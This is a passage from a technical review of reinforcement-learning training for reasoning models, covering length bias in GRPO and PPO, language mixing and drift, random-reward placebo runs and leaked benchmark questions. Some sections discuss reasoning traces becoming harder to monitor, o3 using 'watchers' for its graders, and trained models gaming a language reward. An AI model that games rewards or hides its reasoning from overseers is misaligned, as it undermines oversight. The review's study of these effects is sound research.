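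Developers also have a reason to keep the division by length. *VL Norm* (He, Luo et al., 2025) shows that longer responses give noisier gradients, with variance roughly proportional to length, so giving them less weight makes training more stable. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B reached 81.1% with GRPO's averaging and 75.5% with Dr. GRPO. The gap was smaller for the 7B model (82.7% against 80.9%), and on mathematics the two methods were within a point.

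### Length growth under PPO

Fatemi and colleagues found another way in which a loss function can favour length. PPO estimates a separate advantage for each token, and a setting called λ controls how far back from the end of the response the final reward reaches. Let T be the number of tokens and R the final reward minus the value model's last prediction. If the value model's predictions change little from token to token, the average advantage is approximately

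$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lambda^{T-1-t}R=\frac{R\,(1-\lambda^{T})}{T\,(1-\lambda)}\approx\frac{R}{T\,(1-\lambda)}$$

At the common default of λ = 0.95, the sum over all tokens is about 20R however long the response is. If R is −0.5, the average penalty per token is 0.05 for a wrong answer of 200 tokens and 0.0125 for one of 800. At λ = 1, every token gets the full R, so the average doesn't depend on length.

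To test whether minimizing the loss makes responses longer, Fatemi and colleagues trained DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received a reward of −0.5. Responses grew longer as the loss fell, which they call "direct evidence" that minimizing the loss causes the growth. But by their own formula, the loss falls whenever responses lengthen, whatever the cause, so the correlation doesn't show this.

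Responses grew longer even though none was ever right, so the reward cannot have favoured longer reasoning. The likely explanation is that, at λ = 0.95, about 95% of the penalty falls on the last 60 tokens, including the token that ends the response, so training makes the model less likely to stop. Fatemi and colleagues prove that, similarly, a negative advantage in GRPO lowers the probability of the final token.

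During GRPO training on four unsolvable problems, response length fell to under 80 tokens. The rewards gave no learning signal, so only the penalty for distance from the reference model remained. The same model wrote much more when trained with the other algorithm, also with no right answers to learn from.

Under both algorithms, responses became shorter as accuracy rose on problems the model could sometimes solve. Further PPO training on eight MATH problems shortened the responses of two distilled models by 54% and 40% on average. Their accuracy fell by about 1 to 3 points on each of three mathematics tests but rose on multiple-choice science questions. These models had learned to write at length by imitating R1, so their responses probably had more to trim than a base model's would.

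The λ effect can't explain every case of length growth. Hu and colleagues set λ to 1, where the formula predicts no push toward longer responses, and their models' responses still grew longer at all four sizes.

### Effects of clipping, data and batch size

Removing the division by length can also make responses longer. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the one behind Dr. GRPO, compares GRPO with Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), which clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The team trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model that accepts both images and text. Both algorithms divide by length. With everything else kept the same, responses lengthened under GRPO and shortened under GSPO.

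Liu, Yin and colleagues explain that, with the usual settings, GSPO's clipping discards more wrong responses than right ones. Right responses then dominate the update, and among these, dividing each response's loss by its length favours short ones. They consider the bias fairly minor in ordinary GRPO, where right and wrong responses are more balanced. When they cancelled the division in GSPO by multiplying each response's loss by its length, average responses grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens in Qwen2.5-7B and from 6,757 to 11,014 in a 30B Qwen3 model. Accuracy also rose. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the rest of the algorithm, so knowing only that a developer divided by length isn't enough to tell whether the division favoured short or long responses.

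The training questions also affected response length. Under GSPO, response length collapsed when the team trained the image model only on ViRL39k, a collection of questions about science, charts and diagrams. Responses grew when the team added mathematics problems from DAPO-MATH-17K. The team attributes the difference to the more complex reasoning that these problems require. This is probably right, but harder questions also produce more wrong answers, which the loss function treats differently from right ones. Changing the data therefore does not completely separate the effect of needing more steps from the effect of the length bias.

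Even the batch setup can reverse the trend. Nohara and colleagues first trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base by collecting responses to 512 questions and using them for 16 updates. Responses became shorter and test scores declined. When they used each batch for only one update, responses lengthened throughout and scores held steady. They suspect that small numerical differences between the generation and training software had built up over the 16 updates. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero also used each large batch of rollouts for 16 updates, yet its responses grew. Results that depend on such details may not hold even in another small run.

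A developer can also change length through the reward. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes a method that adds guidance from a teacher model to RL. In one run with a 4B model, the reward penalized length only in correct answers. Those answers stayed below about 4,000 tokens, while wrong ones grew to between 9,000 and 12,000, close to the limit. The average length in such a run would rise mostly because of wrong answers.

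### Whether longer responses are more accurate

Some of the extra text may still be useful. Nohara and colleagues trained three small models with length penalties of varying strength and found that, on most tests, accuracy was highest at an intermediate response length. The best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, while the version trained without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. Doubling the token limit during testing did not change the pattern in the model they checked, so cut-off responses were not the cause.

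The exceptions were two of the three models on AIME 2025, the hardest of the mathematics tests. Their scores kept rising as their responses lengthened, from 27.4% to 35.6% for one and from 13.3% to 21.5% for the other. Perhaps even their longest responses were shorter than the best length for problems this hard.

Nohara and colleagues also took the most common answer from many attempts at each problem. This answer was right more often in the models with longer responses, even where single-attempt accuracy had levelled off or fallen. Longer reasoning seems to have made the right answer the most common one on more problems, while making individual attempts more likely to give a different answer. Researchers who measured only single-attempt accuracy could wrongly conclude that the additional reasoning did not help.

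### What lengthened R1-Zero's responses

Without the training code, outsiders cannot tell whether R1-Zero had the length bias. The objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by response length. It uses the probability ratio of the whole rollout, and if DeepSeek's code followed it exactly, long and short wrong answers would have had equal weight. But the printed formula may be a simplification. *DeepSeek-R1* cites the 2024 paper for GRPO, and that paper's version does divide by length. *DeepSeek-R1* also warns that a low clipping threshold can cut off the gradient for many tokens, which suggests that the code clipped token by token.

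The finished models provide some indirect evidence. Liu and colleagues measured the average length, in characters, of right and wrong answers to the same MATH questions before and after DeepSeek's training:

| Answers | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 621 | 4,965 | 8.0 times |
| Wrong | 1,039 | 8,206 | 7.9 times |

If the length bias had driven most of the growth, wrong answers should have grown by a larger factor than right ones, but both grew by almost the same factor. The division also favours shorter right answers, so it cannot by itself explain why these became eight times as long. The comparison is imperfect because the averages leave out responses that hit the token limit, which were probably among the longest and might have raised the figure for wrong answers. But the questions R1-Zero still got wrong were probably harder than those V3-Base got wrong,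 which would have lengthened its wrong answers even without a bias.

The token limit is the only cause of length growth that DeepSeek itself identifies. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes a jump in both response length and performance to raising the limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Part of such a jump can occur before the model learns anything. If 5% of responses had been stopping at the old limit and now ran to 50,000 tokens, the average length would rise by about 860 tokens. Training can then add to the increase, because responses between the old and new limits can now reach an answer and earn the accuracy reward, whereas before they were cut off and earned none.

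When He et al. trained a 3B model on Countdown, response length depended heavily on how they treated overlong responses. Responses were longest when they left the cut-off ones out of the update, and shortest when they penalized responses for approaching the limit. In R1-Zero, performance jumped along with length when the new limit took effect at step 8,200, which suggests that some of the additional tokens led to right answers. But the new limit can't explain the growth from hundreds of tokens to thousands, because most of that growth came earlier.

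DeepSeek's choice of GRPO may have allowed responses to grow without causing the growth, because PPO's per-token penalties add up over a long response. With a penalty weight of 0.001 and an average distance of 0.1 per token, a response of 10,000 tokens would lose one point, as much as it could earn for a right answer. DeepSeek reports no test of this idea, but the idea fits the extra growth Hu and colleagues saw without the penalty.

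Repetition also added some length, though DeepSeek does not say how much. When it collected R1-Zero's traces to help train R1, it used a filter to detect repetitive ones.

That leaves the simplest explanation, that hard problems take more steps. This could lengthen responses over time even if the training questions did not get harder. Once R1-Zero solved an easy question on every attempt, it learned nothing more from that question, so more of the training came from questions where a longer attempt might succeed. This fits the large improvement on the hardest MATH problems. It also explains why correct answers grew longer, which the length bias does not. But it would not justify long responses to easy questions, and DeepSeek acknowledges that the later R1 model still overthinks some of those.

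## Experiments on language mixing and language drift

DeepSeek left language mixing in R1-Zero but tried to remove it from R1, and in the process ran an early controlled experiment on it. Later researchers have studied either mixing, mostly of English and Chinese, or language drift. The two are easy to confuse because a reward for correct answers penalizes neither.

### DeepSeek's explanation and its language reward

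Guo and colleagues suspect that R1-Zero mixes languages because V3-Base was trained mostly on Chinese and English data. The RL questions were also all in Chinese or English.

An experiment with Japanese supports the idea that pretraining matters. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) reports that one model still reasoned in English after about 15,000 GRPO steps, while another, with extra pretraining on Japanese text, switched entirely to Japanese within a few hundred. It concludes that a model needs both the extra pretraining and a reward for using Japanese. This fits how GRPO works, since a reward can't reinforce Japanese reasoning that the model never samples.

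*DeepSeek-R1* gives the formula for R1's language consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek added this fraction to the other rewards. If accuracy and format are worth one point each, a correct trace with 96% of its words in the target language scores 2.96, while a wrong trace entirely in the target language scores 2. When some answers are right and others wrong, correctness therefore affects the reward more than language does.

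When every answer is right, GRPO magnifies small differences in language. Suppose four correct rollouts have language scores of 1, 1, 1 and 0.96. Their standard deviation is only 0.017, so the last rollout gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as if it alone had the wrong answer. GRPO can therefore heavily penalize a few foreign words on easy questions.

DeepSeek tested the reward by training a model with and without it for about 5,000 steps. Language consistency gradually deteriorated without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably on mathematics and slightly worse on programming.

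This loss is weak evidence that mixing helps models reason, though later papers often cite it as a hint that it does. DeepSeek ran the experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, not R1 or R1-Zero, and published curves without final scores or repeated runs. The language reward could also lower performance even if mixing isn't useful, because part of each update now goes towards vocabulary. The loss also doesn't always appear. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes earlier work in which an accuracy-only reward reduced a small model's language consistency to zero, and adding a consistency term restored it without lowering accuracy.

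Other language rewards are easier to exploit. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) examines M-Thinker, a method that passes or fails a whole response on whether it is in the target language. When researchers combined this check with a stronger model's reward for the content of the reasoning, the trained model often wrote mostly in Chinese and English, with just enough of the target language to pass. DeepSeek's reward should be harder to exploit this way because it counts words.

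Such rewards, like the penalty in SRPO, make finished models poor evidence about what RL does by default. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, describes a penalty for any non-English tokens in the response to an English prompt, including the reasoning.

### Mixing before and after RL

The most detailed counts come from Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They gave ten models the MATH-500 problems in English and Chinese and counted switches between the two languages, ignoring formulas and variable names. On English problems, the models almost never switched. On Chinese problems, the rates varied widely:

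| Model | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Tokens not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 32.2% | 9.95 | 2.53% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
| R1-Zero | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| R1 | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

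Li and colleagues identify RL with verifiable rewards as the critical stage that leads to language mixing. Both QwQ models switch languages more often than the Qwen2.5 models, which supports this. But the two QwQ models differ greatly from each other, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of RL from that of other training stages, such as SFT.

R1-Zero is a cleaner case because it had no SFT, and its results point the other way. It switched languages on fewer problems than its base model, V3-Base. Li and colleagues set V3-Base aside because it tended to ramble about irrelevant things without stopping. They also suggest that R1-Zero's rate is low because they always took the most probable next token, whereas DeepSeek sampled at random during training. They reached the DeepSeek models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to other hosting companies, so faulty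 hosting is another possible explanation.

R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1 on some measures but not others. It switched about a twentieth as often, but the share of its tokens in the other language was more than twice as high. Apparently, R1-Zero rarely changed language but wrote a long passage when it did, while R1 often inserted a single word or phrase. DeepSeek's language reward could have produced this difference, because a stray technical term barely changes the share of words in the target language. A small replication that reports only the share of responses with a switch would miss this difference.

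### A distilled model during RL

To see how RL might encourage mixing, Li and colleagues turned to checkpoints from a smaller model. Other researchers had trained it with GRPO from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. Li and colleagues sampled responses to English MATH-500 problems at each checkpoint:

| RL step | Responses with mixing | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
|---|---|---|---|
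| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |
| 2,400 | 100% | 0.688 | None left |

Li and colleagues propose that language mixing became more common because mixed responses scored above average, so GRPO gave them positive advantages. As with reflection, this can happen if mixing merely occurs alongside correct answers, even if it doesn't help produce them.

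The numbers fit this explanation up to step 800, although mixing fell between steps 400 and 600. At step 1,200 the single-language responses scored higher, which contradicts the claim that mixed responses consistently did better. But this reversal is also weak evidence, because all the percentages and scores are consistent with 64 responses per checkpoint, which would mean that only nine responses at step 1,200 used a single language. With samples this small, the initial gap between 0.438 and 0.281 could also be chance.

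This model mixed languages in a quarter of its responses before RL and in all of them afterwards, while in the same paper two larger models distilled from R1 never switched languages on English problems. Model size or the sampling method might explain the difference, but Li and colleagues do not discuss it. Until someone repeats the measurement, the rise to 100% is weak evidence of what happens in larger models.

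The starting model further limits the conclusion. It had learned to reason by imitating R1, so RL may have amplified language mixing that it had picked up from R1. DeepSeek removed mixed-language traces from the distillation data, so the model could not have simply copied them unless some slipped through the filter. The data also taught the model to write long solutions in both Chinese and English, which may have made it easier to switch between them.

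In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) compared three distilled models with the models DeepSeek had started from. They identified the language of every line in a trace and calculated the entropy of the language shares, which is zero when a trace uses one language and rises as the languages become more evenly mixed. On logic puzzles, average entropy was higher in all three distilled models, and the largest increase was from 0.07 to 0.23. Most of the increase came from puzzles in languages such as French and Arabic. Entropy stayed near zero on English puzzles, while on Chinese puzzles it rose slightly in two models and fell in the third. Distillation can therefore increase mixing, but this doesn't explain why the 1.5B model mixed languages on English problems.

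DeepSeek's own test of the language reward has the same limitation, since it also used a distilled model. Language mixing grew during RL in both experiments, but neither shows that RL would produce it in a base model that hadn't been trained on distilled traces. Repeating the 1.5B run from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the base model DeepSeek fine-tuned to make the distilled one, would be an inexpensive way to find out.

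### Mixing on harder problems

Wang and colleagues also found that mixing generally increased with difficulty. Their logic puzzles feature characters who either always lie or always tell the truth, and adding characters makes a puzzle harder. In most of the 12 models they plotted, entropy rose as the number of characters increased from two to eight. The pattern was the same on mathematics questions from a multilingual exam. In the 70B model distilled from R1, average entropy was 0.11 on elementary questions, 0.32 on high-school questions and 0.39 on college questions.

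Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages slightly more often per token in longer responses, so length alone does not explain the pattern. Some switches came when the model was stuck. It would write in Chinese that its work might be wrong, then continue in English, though it often still failed to solve the problem.

A small replication that trains on easy English questions may therefore produce little mixing, even if the same recipe would produce plenty on other questions. The questions' language matters as well as their difficulty. Wang and colleagues found the most mixing when the question was in neither English nor Chinese. They also converted the activity at each layer of the distilled models into its most likely next token. On Hindi puzzles, tokens in Latin script dominated the middle layers, and their share rose with difficulty, as it did in the written traces.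 These models seem to rely more on their strongest languages when a problem is hard.

All of this evidence comes from finished models, none of which is R1-Zero. It helps predict where language mixing will appear, but it can't show that RL caused the mixing.

### Whether mixing improves the answers

To test whether switching languages helps, Li and colleagues removed every English word from QwQ-32B-Preview's choices for its next token as it answered Chinese problems. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017). But on 118 fill-in questions from China's college entrance exam, the model did better when it had to stay in Chinese.

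The first result shows that QwQ-32B-Preview relied on its English words, but not that it benefited from changing language. Many switches supplied a technical term, such as "undefined", which takes one token in English and two in Chinese. Blocking such a term forces the model to use wording it would not normally choose, which could lower accuracy by itself. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

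They then changed one language switch at a time, either blocking a natural one or forcing one where the model had been uncertain about which language to use. For the exam questions, they labelled 2,670 such positions. The switch made no difference to whether the final answer was correct at 76% of them, helped at 14%, and hurt at 10%. This is a better design because both versions share the same beginning. However, each label rests on a single continuation, and changing almost any word early in a long solution can change its ending. A useful control would replace a word with a synonym in the same language.

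Li and colleagues also trained a small network to predict from the model's internal activity which language switches would help. Using it to block or force switches raised accuracy by 1.6 points on MATH-500 and 2.9 on the exam questions, averaged over five splits of the data. The gains are modest, and the results varied between splits by about two-thirds as much as the gains.

Wang and colleagues got a different result for Chinese when they restricted which scripts models could reason in. On Chinese logic puzzles, three distilled models did about as well when restricted to Chinese characters as when unrestricted. On Hindi puzzles, restricting the reasoning to Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% compared with unrestricted reasoning. Allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing one of them. This suggests that the benefit comes from using a language the model reasons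 well in, and that mixing may only be a sign that the model is shifting toward that language.

Wang and colleagues also cite *Logic-RL*, a replication trained on logic puzzles, in which responses without mixing were more accurate. By contrast, *Pushing on Multilingual Reasoning Models with Language-Mixed Chain-of-Thought* (2025) used SFT to teach a 4B and an 8B model to reason in English while keeping names, quotations and key terms in Korean. In most cases they outscored versions trained to reason in only one of the two languages. But the researchers designed that mixture to avoid translation errors, so the result doesn't show that RL finds a useful mixture by itself. The evidence is too uneven to support Li and colleagues' description of mixing as a "strategic reasoning behavior".

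### A definition of language drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, ask a broader question: does anything in reasoning RL keep traces close to human language? They treat human language as a probability distribution P over traces z and answers y for each prompt x, and the model as another distribution π. Drift is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

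$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\sum_{z,y}P(z,y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{P(z,y\mid x)}{\pi(z,y\mid x)}\right]$$

Drift is zero when the model writes the same things people would write, with the same frequencies, and becomes large when the model hardly ever writes things that people do.

The order of the two distributions strongly affects the measured drift. If a model wrote like a human half the time and produced gibberish the other half, its drift would be at most ln 2, or about 0.69. A model that always gave the same flawless English solution would have infinite drift, because it would never write the other solutions people write. The definition therefore penalizes a loss of variety severely and gibberish only mildly, which is nearly the opposite of what matters to someone trying to read the traces.

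### The three theorems

Sullivan and Koller prove three theorems about this quantity. The first is that RL places no upper limit on drift. They model an RL run as any sequence of checkpoints in which the expected reward never falls. To prove the theorem, they imagine a model that always writes the least human-like trace possible and then gives the right answer. Blending more and more of this model into the original produces checkpoints whose reward never falls while drift grows without limit. The proof shows that such a path exists, but it doesn't show that training would follow it.

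It also leaves out R1-Zero's penalty for distance from a reference model. A penalty with one fixed reference could rule out some of these paths. But DeepSeek regularly replaced R1-Zero's reference, so the penalty probably slowed drift more than it limited total drift.

The second theorem is that SFT does limit how far a model can drift from human language. SFT pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples, including their traces, and those examples are a fixed distance from human language. The limit may be high if the examples are strange. Sullivan and Koller point out that a particular SFT run can still drift further than a particular RL run.

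The third theorem states that for any cap on drift, a looser cap allows a higher maximum reward. Sullivan and Koller draw their most worrying conclusions from it, that developers cannot constrain drift without constraining performance and that reasoning may become harder to monitor as models improve.

The proof depends on counting changes in the *answers* as drift. To maximize reward, a model must put all its probability on the best answer to each question. People sometimes give other answers, so the model's distribution has to move away from theirs. Suppose people answer a question correctly 80% of the time. A model answers it correctly 99% of the time, and for each answer it writes exactly the kind of reasoning that people who give that answer write. Its drift is

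$$0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.99}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.01}\approx 0.43$$

If the model's accuracy rises to 99.99%, its drift rises to 1.34, even though its traces are as readable as before. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that higher rewards require less legible reasoning.

Sullivan and Koller anticipate part of this objection. They argue that when most people can't solve a problem, human traces mostly lead to wrong answers, so a model that wrote those traces and then gave right answers would have to be using the words with different meanings. But the model could instead write the rare correct solutions more often. An expert's proof is unusual among human attempts, yet other experts can read it.

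They also leave open how much a given limit on drift would reduce reward in practice, and they have not tested the third theorem experimentally. They cite DeepSeek's language reward as a possible example of the trade-off, but the test of that reward found only a slight loss, confined to programming.

### Thirty runs on grade-school mathematics

The theorems do not predict when drift will happen. Sullivan and Koller note that RL tends to find solutions close to the starting model, which should limit drift. They hypothesize that drift is a side effect of learning new behaviour, so it should appear when a task is new to the base model but not when sharpening the model's existing behaviour is enough.

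To test this, they trained three base models, Llama-3.2-1B, Gemma-3-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, on GSM8K. They trained each model separately with SFT on the dataset's written solutions and with RL using DAPO's variant of GRPO. They ran each combination with five random seeds, for 30 runs in total. Responses were limited to 256 tokens.

One experiment measured legibility because KL divergence from human language can't be measured directly. Three small instruction-tuned models read each reasoning trace cut off at ten points, from the very beginning to 90% of the way through, without seeing the question. A trace counted as legible if these readers could guess the answer the original model went on to give, whether or not it was correct. In a second test, the readers were the other four models trained from the same base with the same method, to show whether separate runs drifted in the same direction.

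The legibility rows below give the difference between RL and SFT, summarized as the area under a curve across the cut-off points. Negative numbers mean the RL traces were less legible.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model accuracy, first answer | 6% | 2% | 41% |
| Base model accuracy, last answer | 2% | 1% | 20% |
| Accuracy after RL | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
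| Legibility to other models, best checkpoints | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| Legibility to other models, similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, best checkpoints | −0.17 | −0.09 | +0.56 |
| Legibility to sibling runs, similar accuracy | −0.15 | −0.14 | +0.39 |

The two rows for base-model accuracy show why Qwen might be different. After answering, the base models invented new questions and answered those too, but the scoring program read only the last answer. Qwen's first answer was already right 41% of the time, so it could gain a lot just by learning to stop there. Sullivan and Koller attribute about two-thirds of its improvement to this. Llama and Gemma rarely had a right answer to stop at, so they had to learn more.

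The results match the hypothesis, and they hold when the compared checkpoints have similar accuracy. The models' answers also depend on the traces. When Sullivan and Koller replaced a trace with one of similar length from another question, the model became much less likely to give its original answer.

However, three models are too few to separate the effect of task novelty from other differences between model families. Qwen was the best of the three at mathematics, but it was also the largest and had different pretraining data. A better test would vary novelty within one family, for example by giving Qwen a task it cannot do or by training Llama on mathematical text before RL. If novelty causes drift, Qwen's traces should become less legible and Llama's more legible.

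The comparison with SFT is also less informative than it looks. SFT trained the models to imitate human solutions, which should make their traces easier to follow. RL traces could therefore be less legible than SFT traces even if RL had not changed the base model's language. Legibility scores for the base models would settle this, but Sullivan and Koller don't report them. The same objection applies to their conclusion that each RL run drifted in its own direction. All five SFT runs imitated the same solutions, so the traces from one would naturally be legible to the models from the others.

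The example traces show how mild the drift was. In one, about a dog's grooming bill, Llama writes "The total cost of the dog is $100", where "the dog" should be "the grooming". In another, it writes "2 - 25 = 23" to find two fewer than 25. These could be early signs of words and symbols changing their meaning, or just the mistakes of a 1B model that gets most questions wrong. The RL traces don't always look worse, either. For a question about a traffic jam, Gemma's SFT trace includes "15 - 15 = 5", while its RL trace reaches the same correct answer with ordinary arithmetic.

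Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that none of their models' traces are as illegible as the strangest ones from models such as o3 and GPT-5. The 256-token limit and grade-school questions may have prevented more illegible reasoning from developing. The runs are reasonable evidence that two small models reason less clearly after RL than after imitating people, but they provide little basis for predicting the vocabulary of a frontier model.

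### Why mixing and drift may have different causes

A trace that switches between English and Chinese can be clear to a reader who knows both, because each word keeps its usual meaning. Bilingual people also switch languages, and Sullivan and Koller doubt in a footnote whether mixing counts as drift under their definition. A trace can also drift entirely in English, as o3's did when "watchers" came to refer to whoever might be grading it.

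Language mixing and language drift probably also have different causes. Mixing depends on which languages the base model knows well and on the language of the question. A model that switches to English for a technical term is using an association it learned in pretraining. When a word drifts to a new meaning, training must have changed how the model uses it, and knowing a second language doesn't explain that change.

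The remedies may not carry over either. DeepSeek's language reward would give a full score to a string of misused English words, so R1's consistent language doesn't guarantee consistent meaning. Counting foreign characters would also miss this problem. A legibility test could wrongly penalize a sensible bilingual trace, because a reader who doesn't know Chinese would score it as illegible.

Still, language mixing can occur alongside incoherent or repetitive text. Mistral-7B's gibberish mixed several languages, and the foreign words in GPT-5.3-Codex's traces were more common in repetitive loops. These cases might share a cause, such as a general breakdown in the model's text, that doesn't necessarily apply to a fluent switch into Chinese.

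None of these experiments measured both language mixing and language drift in the same run. Li and colleagues counted language switches but did not check whether words had changed their meaning, and Sullivan and Koller tested legibility on English questions without counting switches. A small zero-RL experiment could measure both by training a bilingual base model on hard questions, with and without the language reward. If the reward stopped the switching but the traces still became harder for bilingual readers to follow, that would be good evidence that mixing and drift have separate causes.

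## Random rewards, leaked benchmarks and too few seeds

Most of the small runs described so far use public math tests to show that RL worked, and many start from Qwen2.5. In 2025 several teams began checking whether the reported gains really showed that RL had worked. In the most surprising check, one popular Qwen model improved almost as much with random rewards as with correct ones.

### Random rewards as a placebo

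Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on a public set of mathematics problems and changed only the reward from run to run. In the random version, every response had a 50% chance of earning a reward of 1, whatever it contained. The model started at 49.4% on MATH-500, and after 300 steps it had improved with every reward they tried:

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
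|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing (random) | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in a LaTeX box | 13.8 points |

The random run works like a placebo in a drug trial. The model still sees the questions, samples responses in the same template and goes through the same number of updates, but its rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something else. Without this run, a researcher would credit all 29.1 points to correct rewards, when their advantage over random rewards is 7.7 points.

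That subtraction is only a rough guide, because the two runs may have improved in different ways. But it shows that a rising score on this test is weak evidence of what the model learned from the reward.

In theory, random rewards should teach nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic grading and describe the strength of the learning signal as

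$$J = 1-\rho^{+}-\rho^{-}$$

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that the grader rewards and ρ⁻ is the share of right answers that it rejects. A coin toss makes both 0.5, so J is zero and the model should drift aimlessly. One study in the survey fits this well. Qwen2.5-7B climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 even with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, close to the 75.9% it reached with clean rewards, but it learned nothing with half of them flipped.

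Random rewards do not favor correct responses, even though many of the rewarded responses happen to be correct. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which penalizes the unrewarded responses, and if most rewarded responses are correct, most penalized ones are too. The probability of a reward mattered little. Shao and colleagues tried 70%, 30% and 0.1%, and each eventually raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. Only a probability of zero left the model unchanged, because identical rewards produce no update.

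The effect depended heavily on the model. Random and incorrect rewards barely changed OLMo2's performance, and only correct rewards improved it much. Llama models also gained little or got worse. Shao and colleagues then tested two published methods that need few or no labelled answers, one using majority votes on the test questions and the other using a single training example. Both worked consistently on Qwen models and often failed on the others. In a revised abstract from February 2026, they warn that large gains on Qwen can arise without "genuine capability improvements".

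### A habit of writing Python

Shao and colleagues suspect that random rewards amplify useful habits from pretraining. Before RL, 65% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses to MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model could not run it and had to predict the output itself. Responses with code were right 60.9% of the time, against 28.0% for the rest. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the rest, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.)

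With random rewards, the share of responses containing code gradually rose to 95.6%. If responses with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, this shift alone would have raised the overall score by about 10 points, roughly half the observed gain.

A prompt can produce a similar gain without training. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, and that of the general model Qwen2.5-7B from 41.6% to 22.2%. Qwen2.5-7B already wrote code in 92% of its responses, and was less accurate in those than in the rest. Its gains from RL came almost entirely from questions where it stopped writing code. RL can therefore improve one Qwen model by encouraging it to write code and another by discouraging it.

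Python use cannot fully explain the improvement, though. In another run, Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if the response contained no Python, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 as much as before. They mention that training may also have made the model repeat itself less.

A random reward doesn't depend on whether the model uses Python, so something else in the training must favor Python. Shao and colleagues propose that it is GRPO's clipping. Suppose clipping stops an update once a token's probability has changed by 20% in the direction of the update. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't rise by 20%, since that would take it above 1, so clipping never blocks the updates that raise it, but does block those that would push it below 0.72. A token with a probability of 0.01 can be clipped in both directions, at 0.012 and 0.008. Random rewards push each token up and down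 equally often, but clipping blocks some of the downward pushes on the likely token and none of the upward ones, so its probability tends to rise.

To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways. Without it, random rewards no longer produced a reliable improvement over 650 steps. But the unclipped runs varied greatly between seeds, and some improved by chance.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with similar settings and found nearly the opposite. Unclipped runs often improved, while clipped ones sometimes declined. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens during training, and Chen and colleagues calculate that the ordinary update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

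This calculation is not decisive. Under random rewards, ordinary updates have no preferred direction, so they partly cancel out and their sum grows only with the square root of their number. The total effect of a constant push grows in proportion to the number of updates, so a push that started 17 times smaller would catch up after about 17², or 290, of them. The repeated runs are better evidence against clipping as the main cause, but the results vary too much for either team's few runs to settle the matter.

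### Leaked test questions

Qwen2.5 may also have learned the test questions themselves during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each question and checked how often they completed the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
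| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

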